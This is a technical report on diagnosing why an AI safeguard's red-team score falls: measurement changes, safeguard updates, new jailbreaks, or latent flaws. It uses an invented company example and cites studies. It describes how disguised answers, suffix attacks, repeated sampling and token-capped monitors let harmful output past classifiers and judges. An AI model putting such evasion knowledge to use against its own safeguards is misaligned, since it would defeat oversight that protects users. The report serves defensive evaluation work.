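# Distinguishing AI safeguard failure from a change in the threat

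## What a safeguard's score measures and why it can fall

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use safeguards to keep users from getting, for instance, working instructions for a chemical weapon. A prompt or procedure that gets past a safeguard is called a jailbreak. Developers therefore keep collections of attacks, run them against the system from time to time, and record the share of attacks that fail. A system that stopped nearly every attack in one test may stop noticeably fewer in the next, and developers have to work out why before they can fix the problem.

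The field has no settled procedure for distinguishing safeguard failure from a change in the threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as limited, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the premise that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that was good enough at launch. Reassessment produces a second score, but comparing it with the first does not show why the score changed.

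### Safeguards and the suites that test them

Two common forms of safeguard are the classifier and the trained refusal. A classifier is a separate model, usually smaller than the main one, that reads text and scores how harmful it is. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the main model's answer, often while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents a pair of these classifiers. A trained refusal is part of the main model, which learns during training to decline certain requests, and the operator has no separate score to inspect or adjust.

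A red-team suite is a stored set of attack prompts or procedures, with some means of judging the results, that testers run repeatedly to measure a safeguard. It provides no protection itself. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for protecting AI agents, requires a new version to pass three tests before it goes into service: a "golden" set of clear-cut cases, an adversarial set of jailbreaks and hard borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. If the results regress during the rollout, the operators keep or restore the old version. This procedure works only as long as the tests and the means of judging them stay constant.

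From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company runs a chat assistant behind three layers: an input classifier, a model trained to refuse, and an output classifier. In January, its testers ran a red-team suite of 500 attack goals, with one attempt at each, and 480 attempts ended without harmful output. In June, they ran the suite again, still with one attempt at each of 500 goals, but with attacks they had collected since January, and 400 attempts ended without harmful output. The company had updated the output classifier between the two runs.

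### The terms behind the number

Measured protection is the share of harmful attempts in a test that end without harmful output. In the example, it fell from 96% in January to 80% in June. The attack success rate (ASR) expresses the same result as the share of attack goals that someone judged the attacker to have achieved, given a stated number of attempts per goal. It rose fivefold, from 4% to 20%.

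The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. If it marks a vague answer about explosives as harmless, the attack counts as stopped. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing the judge from the standard it stands in for, which is what the company would count as harmful if an expert looked at every answer.

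A classifier's threshold is the score above which it flags an item. With a threshold of 0.7, the system blocks a prompt that scores 0.8 and passes one that scores 0.6. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items flagged, so a classifier that flags 150 of 200 harmful prompts has a rate of 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, so flagging 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts gives a rate of 1%. Together the two rates form the classifier's operating point. Developers usually choose the false-positive rate first, because harmless users vastly outnumber attackers. They decide what share of harmless traffic they are willing to block, score a sample of harmless prompts, and set the threshold at the score that only that share exceeds.

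The last term, AUROC, involves no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so at an AUROC of 0.9 the harmful item scores higher in nine pairs out of ten. Researchers like it because it sums up a classifier in one figure. But AUROC does not measure how many requests a particular threshold will misclassify, as *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal signals against twelve families of jailbreak. On the open model Llama-3, the MTK detector reached an AUROC of 0.918 for a family of attacks that add a suffix to the request. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 0.2% of those attacks.

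Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is then 0.92. If only the top 5% of harmless prompts exceed the classifier's threshold, every attack scores below it and the classifier catches none.

A classifier's true-positive rate also differs from measured protection, because the model may refuse a harmful prompt that the input classifier misses, or the output classifier may block the answer. The 96% and the 80% measure the whole stack, so they can't be used to identify which layer let the extra attacks through.

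### Four ways for the score to fall

A lower score can come about because

1. the measurement changed;
2. the safeguard changed;
3. the threat changed; or
4. a changed threat exposed a weakness that the safeguard had all along.

A safeguard's score can change because the measurement changed, even when the system is just as safe as before. For example, the score depends on the number of attempts. If an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding on one try, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how quickly this grows. Suppose that each goal in the January suite had a 4% chance of success per attempt. Six attempts per goal instead of one would have produced an ASR of about 22%, which is more than the whole fall in the example, with the same system and the same attacks. Using a different judge, or one that errs more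 often on a new style of answer, can distort the score in a similar way.

The cleanest evidence that a safeguard has changed comes from holding the prompts fixed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. It kept the prompts, probes and thresholds the same and replaced the underlying model with an updated version, as happens when a supplier ships a new release. New attacks therefore could not explain any change in the results. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18, so the typical harm was to harmless users. In one, it fell to half or less, which made the probe more permissive than its owner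 had intended.

A safeguard's score can fall when the safeguard stays the same but its inputs change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and never updated it. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The data are old, and the team partly simulated the traffic by sampling jailbreaks in proportion to their popularity on a website. Still, only the inputs varied, which leaves little room for another explanation.

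The fourth cause is a new attack that exploits a weakness the safeguard has always had. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's own system. The company's earlier output classifier read the model's answer without the prompt, and it had done well in testing. Then testers tried a family of attacks in which the model disguises its answer so that the meaning depends on the prompt. Such answers looked harmless when read alone, and the classifier passed them. The researchers then tried an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system, or about half the rate. Two findings are limited evidence, though, and the systems guarded different Claude models. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than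 the output classifier it replaced.

A latent weakness of this kind comes from how the safeguard was built, trained, calibrated or updated, but it starts to matter only when the inputs change. "The safeguard failed" and "the threat shifted" are then both true, but neither is a sufficient explanation, because the score would have held if either the flaw or the new attacks had been absent. An evaluator who blames only the shift will collect examples of the new attack and leave the flaw in place for the next variant. An evaluator who blames only the safeguard may look for a bad update and find none, since the classifier hasn't changed since it scored well.

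Some operators use a reasoning model as a monitor and cap the length of its reply to save money. If the model reaches the cap before it gives a verdict, the reply comes back empty, and the software records a default score as if it were the monitor's. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found this failure with OpenAI's o3 as the monitor. Half of the harmless inputs received a valid score at a cap of 46 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while harmful inputs with an attack suffix needed a cap of 117 to reach the same rate. Any cap between those figures works for most of the harmless inputs and fails for most of the attacks. Leong's comparison does not separate the effect of harmfulness from that of input length, so longer harmless inputs might fail in the same way.

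The line between a change in the threat and a latent weakness is partly a matter of judgement, because every classifier that misses a new attack lacks something. The label "latent weakness" is worth using when an evaluator can identify a specific design choice that could have been different, such as hiding the prompt from the output classifier or using training data that let a classifier rely on a shortcut. The detector of Piet and colleagues had no examples of the later jailbreaks in its training data, and on the published evidence its failure is better classed as a change in the threat.

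### New attacks, new proportions, new definitions

"The threat changed" can mean two different things. Attackers may use a kind of attack that is new to the safeguard, like the disguised answers that defeated Anthropic's output classifier. Or they may use familiar methods in a different mix, which can change the score a lot by itself. Suppose a system stops 98% of attacks from one family and 58% from another. If the harder family grows from 5% to 45% of the suite, measured protection falls from 96% to 80%. That is the whole fall in the running example, though the system is exactly as good against each family as before.

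It is better not to call a changed definition of harm a threat shift, since users may be sending the same prompts as before. If a company permitted a type of request in January and forbids it in June, answers that used to be acceptable now count as successful attacks. The definition is often vaguer than a percentage suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy for one prompt, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for the other seven. When January's score is compared with June's, a new definition is a change in the measurement, but the company still has work to do because its classifiers never learned the new category. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper on a commercial guardrail from the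 security company Sangfor, makes the same distinction between new forms of attack, which drift away from learned patterns, and new categories of harm, which fall outside the guardrail's list.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a close parallel from statistics. It examines a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% of the time in Maryland. The paper's method divides such a loss among three causes: an increase in hard cases that the training data already contained, a change in the outcome for people with similar recorded characteristics, and poor performance on people whom the training data rarely or never included. For safeguards, these roughly correspond to a change in the proportions of familiar cases, a new definition of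 harm, and new kinds of attack. The paper separates the causes because "different distribution shifts require different solutions."

### Why the verdict decides the repair

Suppose that the update in the running example lowered every score from the output classifier by 0.2 and that the company kept its threshold at 0.7. A harmful answer that used to score 0.8 now scores 0.6 and gets through. The classifier still ranks answers in the same order, so its AUROC is unchanged. An engineer who blames attackers will retrain the classifier on June's attacks. That may well help against those attacks, but the threshold will still be set for the old scores, and January's attacks will still get through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 fixes the problem in an afternoon. Shire and Kim did the equivalent with their probes, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts with no new labels. The false-positive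 rate returned to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase.

Suppose instead that a new kind of attack scores 0.1, like much of the ordinary traffic. No threshold will separate the two, because one low enough to catch the attack would also block a large share of the company's harmless users. Tehabsim and colleagues also saw this kind of failure. On Llama-3, their adaptation of a detector called HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for the suffix family, meaning it ranked the attacks below harmless prompts about nine times in ten. Biswas (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that three released detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of about 1% or less. Lowering the threshold helps little with such attacks unless harmless text scores even lower, but retraining can improve detection. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its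 own labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks instead of 4%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Some latent weaknesses cannot be fixed by either remedy. An output classifier that doesn't receive the prompt cannot learn to detect a meaning that only the prompt supplies, no matter how many examples it is trained on, so Anthropic had to change the classifier's input.

Applying every repair at once is also unsafe, because a repair that helps on one model can reduce detection on another. Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of the suffix family to the reference data that MTK uses for comparison, and reset the threshold each time. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, with modestly worse results elsewhere. On Mistral, another open model, the same change reduced detection of the suffix family and cut average detection of the other eleven families from 47% to between 10% and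 14%.

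## Checking that the drop is real

Before looking for a cause, the company in the example should check that the drop is real. A score can drop by chance. It can also drop because the testers made more attempts per goal or because the judge started making different mistakes.

### Sampling error

The 500 attacks in each period are a sample of the attacks the testers could have run, and another 500 of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. If the attacks are independent, a success rate *p* over *n* attacks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). January and June used different attacks, so the two variances add, and the standard error of the drop is

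√(0.96 × 0.04/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) ≈ 0.020.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is ±3.9 points here. By this calculation, the true drop is probably between 12 and 20 points.

A suite of 500 attacks may contain far fewer than 500 independent ones, though. Testers who find a template that works often produce variants by changing the topic or a few details, and those variants tend to succeed or fail together. The tenth variant therefore adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it by multiplying the variance by a "design effect" of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For attacks, *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the intra-template correlation, which is 0 if variants behave like unrelated attacks and 1 if all the variants of a template succeed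 or fail together.

Suppose each suite consists of 50 templates with ten variants each, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 attacks give about as much information as 91 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.5 ≈ 2.35, and the interval widens to ±9.2 points. The drop is still distinguishable from zero, but its true size could be from about 7 to 25 points.

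A bigger suite helps much less if the testers enlarge it by adding variants:

| Attacks in each period | Design effect | 95% interval around the 16-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 500 independent attacks | 1 | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 independent attacks | 1 | ±2.8 points |
| 50 templates × 10 variants | 5.5 | ±9.2 points |
| 50 templates × 20 variants | 10.5 | ±8.9 points |
| 100 templates × 10 variants | 5.5 | ±6.5 points |

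Going from ten variants to twenty doubles the size of the test and narrows the interval by 0.3 points. Clustering matters even more when the drop is small. A fall from 96% to 91% would look real if the 500 attacks were independent (±3.0 points), but not if they came from 50 templates with a correlation of 0.5 (±7.1 points).

The 0.5 is an assumption. If the company recorded which template each attack came from, it can use its own data instead. The simplest way to do this is to draw whole templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original suite, and then recompute the drop. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

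Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports the company's tests of the model, including a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while it works. In one setting, the attack success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic switched on an extra safeguard. That was one more success in 2,800 attempts, and the company rightly treats it as noise. The attempts were also clustered, with 200 at each of 14 scenarios, and in each setting every success came from a single scenario. For a claim about scenarios in general, the sample size is closer to 14 than to 2,800.

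### Attempts per goal

Using more attacks, or at least more templates, will reduce sampling error, but it won't fix a comparison between two different quantities, which is the main worry of Chouldechova and colleagues. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a distribution of attack goals, and conditions such as the attacker's resources. The evaluator ought to define that probability first. Comparing two ASRs is then sound if the two probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each ASR is a good estimate of its own probability, which they call measurement validity.

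Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. That comparison would be invalid however many patients took part. The equivalent mistake in red teaming is easy to miss because both numbers are called "attack success rate".

Their main case is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model. One attack scored 89% and the other 31%. The first varied the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. For each goal it drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the goal counted as achieved if the judge found that response harmful. The other attack got one response per goal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least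 one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, so an attack that nearly always fails can still get a very high score.

To find out how much the settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with the original 100 prompts. They drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings and calculated the ASR in two ways. With one attempt per prompt, the ASR stayed near 20% under almost every setting and changed only under the most random ones. When a prompt counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These effects cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts.

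They also tested plain requests with no jailbreak. They took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and submitted each one 50 times to the smaller Llama 2. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one answer as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were not clearly harmful, so the 83% figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. But the result shows that an attack needs to beat simple repetition before anyone credits its method.

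The average success rate per attempt is therefore not enough to predict the ASR for more attempts. Suppose that 4% of attempts succeed in January. If 20 of the 500 goals always succeed and the other 480 never do, 50 attempts per goal will still give an ASR of 4%. If every goal has a 4% chance of success on each attempt, 50 attempts per goal will give an ASR of 87%. A company that made one attempt per goal in January and ten in June can't convert one figure into the other with a formula. It needs a record of every attempt in June so that it can compare the first attempt at each goal with January's.

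In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. In a separate test on coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded when the model used extended thinking, but with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 27, so the weaknesses were concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

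The two ways of counting can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on its extra safeguard for Claude Mythos 5, another model in the same coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be noise, but a reader who saw only one of them would think the result was more settled than it was.

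People also lose track of a figure's test conditions when they repeat it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gave the success rate of attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 "in coding environments" as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. The coding table in Anthropic's system card for that model gives much lower rates, 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200 with extended thinking, and 0.7% and 17.5% without it. VentureBeat's three figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* correctly reports. VentureBeat attributes the 4.7% to that benchmark later in the same article. It also puts the 63.0% near a figure of 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which does come from the coding test, at 200 attempts. A reader comparing the two would infer a slight improvement in coding, but the card's figures at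 200 attempts are 10.0% for Opus 4.5 and 70.0% for Sonnet 4.5.

The drop from the old 4.7% to 0.2% for Opus 5 does not establish a twentyfold improvement, because Anthropic replaced the benchmark between the two cards.

The number of attempts is only one of the conditions that have to match. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers also use the label "Top-1" for two different calculations. Some count a goal as achieved if any attack in the set succeeds against it. Others compute each attack's success rate across all the goals and report the highest. If ten attacks each succeed against a different tenth of the goals, the ASR is 100% by the first method and 10% by the second.

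The score also depends on whether the attackers tuned their methods on the goals and system used in the test. In the Opus 5 card, the coding attacker had practised on the same scenarios, but with earlier models. The computer-use attacker optimised directly against its test cases. If the example company's January attacks came from a public collection and its June attacks came from testers who had spent weeks with the live system, the June score would be lower even if the two groups were equally skilled.

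### Judge error

Testers see the judge's verdicts, and only a careful human reading shows which answers were really harmful. Let *a* be the true attack success rate, with one attempt per goal. Like the safeguard's classifiers, the judge has a true-positive rate (TPR) and a false-positive rate (FPR) of its own, which here apply to the model's answers. Harmful answers make up a share *a* of the total and harmless ones the remaining 1 − *a*, so on average

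ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Solving for *a* gives the correction:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the true rate is 10% in both periods and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers. With an FPR of 2%, the expected ASR is 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%. If the FPR rises to 10%, the expected ASR becomes 9% + 9% = 18%, although attackers succeed as often as before. False positives have such a large effect because most answers in a typical run are harmless, so the judge has many chances to label a harmless answer as harmful.

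A large enough change in the judge could account for the whole drop in the running example. If the true rate were about 2.3% in both months and the judge's TPR stayed at 90%, an FPR of 2% would produce January's reported 4%, and an FPR of about 18% would produce June's 20%.

The correction works only if the error rates are accurate for the period being scored. For the 18% score, the correct FPR of 10% gives (18 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 10%, which is the true rate. January's FPR of 2% gives 18.2%, which is slightly further from the true rate than the raw score. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, the company divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the ASR becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

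Checking the judge's overall accuracy is not enough, because a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report a difference that isn't there. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems, each of which gives a harmful answer to half of the attacks. Their judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet on average it reports an ASR of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if, for instance, it catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches only 76% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones.

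Real judges do this too. In work by Andriushchenko and colleagues that the paper cites, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking. Answer length may also matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured ASR fell as models produced longer outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors caused the fall, since extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless. If the June run allowed longer answers than the January run, that alone could have lowered the score.

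### How badly judges can fail

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests whether automated judges stay accurate under red-teaming conditions. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to run five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 of the answers on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counting as harmful. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the outside raters 95% of the time on whether an answer was harmful. They compared the human ratings with the verdicts of four automated judges.

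Three kinds of change can affect a judge's error rate. Attacks can distort a model's answers until they no longer resemble the text used to develop the judge (attack shift). A judge validated on one model's answers may misclassify another model's answers because their style differs (model shift). Some subjects are harder to judge than others, so a different mix of requests changes the error rate (data shift).

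For the tests of attack and model shift, the researchers balanced the data so that half of the answers were harmful and guessing would score 50%. The HarmBench judge was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised requests, and it reached 58% on a larger Gemma model's answers to the same kind of request. Moving the threshold would not have solved the problem. A judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers, depending on the attack, and at 0.48 it ranks harmful answers slightly below harmless ones.

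Data shift was also large. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. That probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose those requests based on accuracy on the same data.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human raters. A company that checks January's and June's verdicts with a second automated judge may therefore repeat the first judge's mistake.

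The comparison with a coin flip applies only to answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because the human raters saw no others. Most attacks end in an outright refusal or something close to it, which a judge can usually recognise. The study left out nearly all of these, so accuracy over every answer in a red-team run would presumably be much better than 50%. Because of the filter, the study also could not measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

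For anyone reading an ASR, though, the flagged answers are the ones that matter, and the raters found only 1,437 of those 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The raters counted an answer as harmful if the model was plainly trying to comply, even when the instructions would not have worked, so the share would have been lower still under a standard that required real help.

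Judge errors inflate ASR more when testers make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 64% of the time. An evaluator who counts one flagged answer as a success will report a high ASR for a system that never failed. One of the five attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* works by repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 trials per request. In the paper's highlighted example, this attack had the highest raw ASR of those compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

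Unlike the formula above, their correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful answers the judge missed, so it understates the true rate if the judge misses many. They also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before concluding that an attack worked, which is sensible for attacks that rely on repetition.

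### Re-scoring January and June

The remedy is to rescore the full answers from both January and June with one judge, using the same model version, instructions and threshold, and then to have people label a sample of answers from each month. This is possible only if the testers saved the answers. If they kept only the verdicts, they will have to repeat the January attacks on the January system, assuming it still exists. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

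Re-scoring removes any difference between two judges, but it doesn't make a single judge equally accurate in both periods, because June's attacks may draw out answers in a style that the judge misclassifies. The company can check for this with the hand-labelled sample. The labellers should work from a written definition of harm and should not know which period an answer comes from or what the judge decided. The sample should include answers that the judge passed as well as answers that it flagged. Otherwise the company won't find harmful answers that the judge missed, which is also the blind spot in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

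For the running example, suppose the re-scoring and labelling went like this:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flagged, of 500 | 30 | 118 |
| Harmful among the flagged (people read all of them) | 18 | 90 |
| Answers the judge passed | 470 | 382 |
| Passed answers that people read | 235 | 191 |
| Harmful among those | 1 | 5 |
| Estimated harmful answers in total | 18 + 2 = 20 | 90 + 10 = 100 |
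| ASR from the judge alone | 6.0% | 23.6% |
| Corrected ASR | 4.0% | 20.0% |

People read half of the answers the judge passed in each period, so each harmful one they found counts as two. The judge caught an estimated 90% of harmful answers in both periods, but its false positive rate rose from 2.5% (12 of 480 harmless answers) to 7% (28 of 400). Putting those rates into the formula gives the same 4% and 20%. Using the judge's flags alone would have overstated the rise by 1.6 points, at 17.6 instead of 16, because its false positive rate went up.

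If the attacks are independent, reading only half of the passed answers widens the interval around the drop from ±3.9 points to about ±4.1. Clustering widens it much more, so a company with limited time would do better to add new templates than to read every answer.

The example's 96% and 80% are corrected in this way, and both come from one attempt at each goal. The 16-point drop is therefore real, meaning that a larger share of attacks actually produced harmful output in June than in January. The attacks and the output classifier both changed between the two runs, and the corrected scores do not show how much each change contributed to the drop.

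## Testing old and new safeguards on old and new attacks

The 96% and 80% results don't show how much of the difference comes from the updated classifier and how much from the new attacks, because nobody ran the updated safeguard on January's attacks or January's safeguard on June's attacks. A crossed test adds those two runs.

### Running the test

1. Restore the January safeguard, meaning every layer that was in service, with its thresholds and the main model's standing instructions.
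2. Freeze both attack sets, so that nobody adds, drops or rewords an attack.
3. Fix the judge, the generation settings and the number of attempts per goal.
4. Run both safeguards on both attack sets.

In the example, measured protection comes out like this:

| | January's attacks | June's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January's safeguard | 96% (480 of 500) | 88% (440 of 500) |
| June's safeguard | 91% (455 of 500) | 80% (400 of 500) |

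The 96% also serves as a check on the restoration. A score of 92% for the restored safeguard on January's attacks would probably mean the engineers had missed something, such as an old threshold, and they would need to find it before interpreting the other cells.

An exact match is unlikely, because language models often answer the same prompt differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between them is noise. In earlier work that Kaplan cites, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively, when researchers repeated the questions. Kaplan also made changes of known strength to find the smallest one the method could detect. The company could similarly loosen a threshold slightly and check that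 measured protection falls.

The generation settings include how much the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. If the company had switched reasoning on between January and June, the change could have hidden damage to the model.

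Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. The errors are more likely to cancel when comparing two safeguards on the same attacks than when comparing one safeguard on two sets of attacks. The company therefore still needs hand-labelled answers from all four runs.

Recorded conversations are harder to reuse than single prompts when testing a different safeguard. An attacker who gets a refusal tries something else, so the later messages respond to answers that the other safeguard might never give. For conversational attacks, the company should instead keep the procedure the same. The same automated attacker, or people of similar skill with the same instructions and time, should start afresh against each safeguard.

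### Splitting the 16 points

Changing the safeguard first takes the score from 96% to 91%, and changing the attacks then takes it to 80%. That assigns 5 points to the safeguard and 11 to the threat. Changing the attacks first takes the score from 96% to 88%, and updating the safeguard then takes it to 80%, which assigns 8 points to each. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the update lowered the score more on June's attacks (8 points) than on January's (5 points). The 3-point difference is the interaction, the part of the drop that appears only when both changes are present.

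A common compromise is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a joint result among the players who produced it. It averages each player's contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. With two players, the calculation is short:

safeguard = ½ × [5 + (16 − 8)] = 6.5 points

threat = ½ × [8 + (16 − 5)] = 9.5 points

The shares add up to the full 16 points, and a change that made no difference in either order would get zero. Averaging also splits the interaction equally, giving 1.5 points to each change. This equal split is a convention about fair division, and the data don't require it.

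For most decisions, the individual runs are more useful than the average. If the company rolls back the update now, it will face June's attacks, so it should expect to regain 8 points rather than the average of 6.5. If it had run January's suite on the new classifier before release, it would have seen a 5-point fall. If it had never updated, it would still have lost 8 points to the new attacks. No action would produce a change of 6.5 or 9.5 points, so those averages are mainly useful when someone needs a single number for each cause.

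In this calculation, "threat" means only the difference between the two attack sets, so it includes any improvement in the testers' skill, even if real attackers haven't changed. "Safeguard" means everything that differed between the two versions, so finding the part responsible requires testing each layer separately.

The 3-point interaction is weak evidence that the update created a weakness that the new attacks exploit, because the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. The update alone multiplied January's 4% attack success rate by 2.25, and the new attacks alone multiplied it by 3. If the two effects multiplied together, the rate would have reached 27%. It reached only 20%, so the interaction is negative on a multiplicative scale.

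The estimate is also noisy. Since both safeguards face the same attacks, the company can compare them goal by goal. Suppose 30 of January's attacks succeeded only against June's safeguard and 5 succeeded only against January's. Randomness alone would split such disagreements about evenly, so 30 to 5 is strong evidence that the update did harm. With *b* and *c* disagreements in the two directions among *n* goals, the standard error of the difference is

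√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

which gives a 95% interval of 5 ± 2.3 points. If the counts for June's attacks are 48 and 8, the update's effect there is 8 ± 2.8 points. The interaction is then 3 ± 3.6 points, which is compatible with zero. The Shapley shares hold up better, at 6.5 ± 1.8 for the safeguard and 9.5 ± 3.4 for the threat. These intervals assume independent attacks, and variants of shared templates would widen them.

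### Estimating combinations that nobody can run

The company can run the missing combinations, but researchers in other fields often can't. An economist who studies a pay gap cannot pay one group of workers at another group's rates. The Oaxaca-Blinder method, published in 1973, estimates the missing combination. Suppose group A averages 12 years of experience and earns $2 an hour for each year, while group B averages 10 years and earns $1.50 for each. The gap is $24 − $15 = $9 an hour. At B's rate, A's two extra years are worth $3, which leaves $6 for the difference in rates. At A's rate they are worth $4, which leaves $5. As in the company's case, the split depends on which difference is counted first.

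Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, extend this approach to prediction models. Their motivating example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A team trains it on general patients, uses it on heart-failure patients and sees it do worse. The method replaces the old data with the new in a fixed sequence, starting with baseline variables such as demographics, then the diagnoses given those variables, then the outcome given both. If E is the model's average loss, and each subscript is 0 for old data and 1 for new, the total change is

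E₁₁₁ − E₀₀₀ = (E₁₀₀ − E₀₀₀) + (E₁₁₀ − E₁₀₀) + (E₁₁₁ − E₁₁₀).

For a red-team suite, the sequence might be the subject of the request, then the attack method used for each subject, then whether an attack with that subject and method succeeds. Feng and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, which most earlier methods lacked. They use Shapley values only to rank individual variables within the diagnosis and outcome terms. The order of the three main terms is fixed, and a different order could give a different split.

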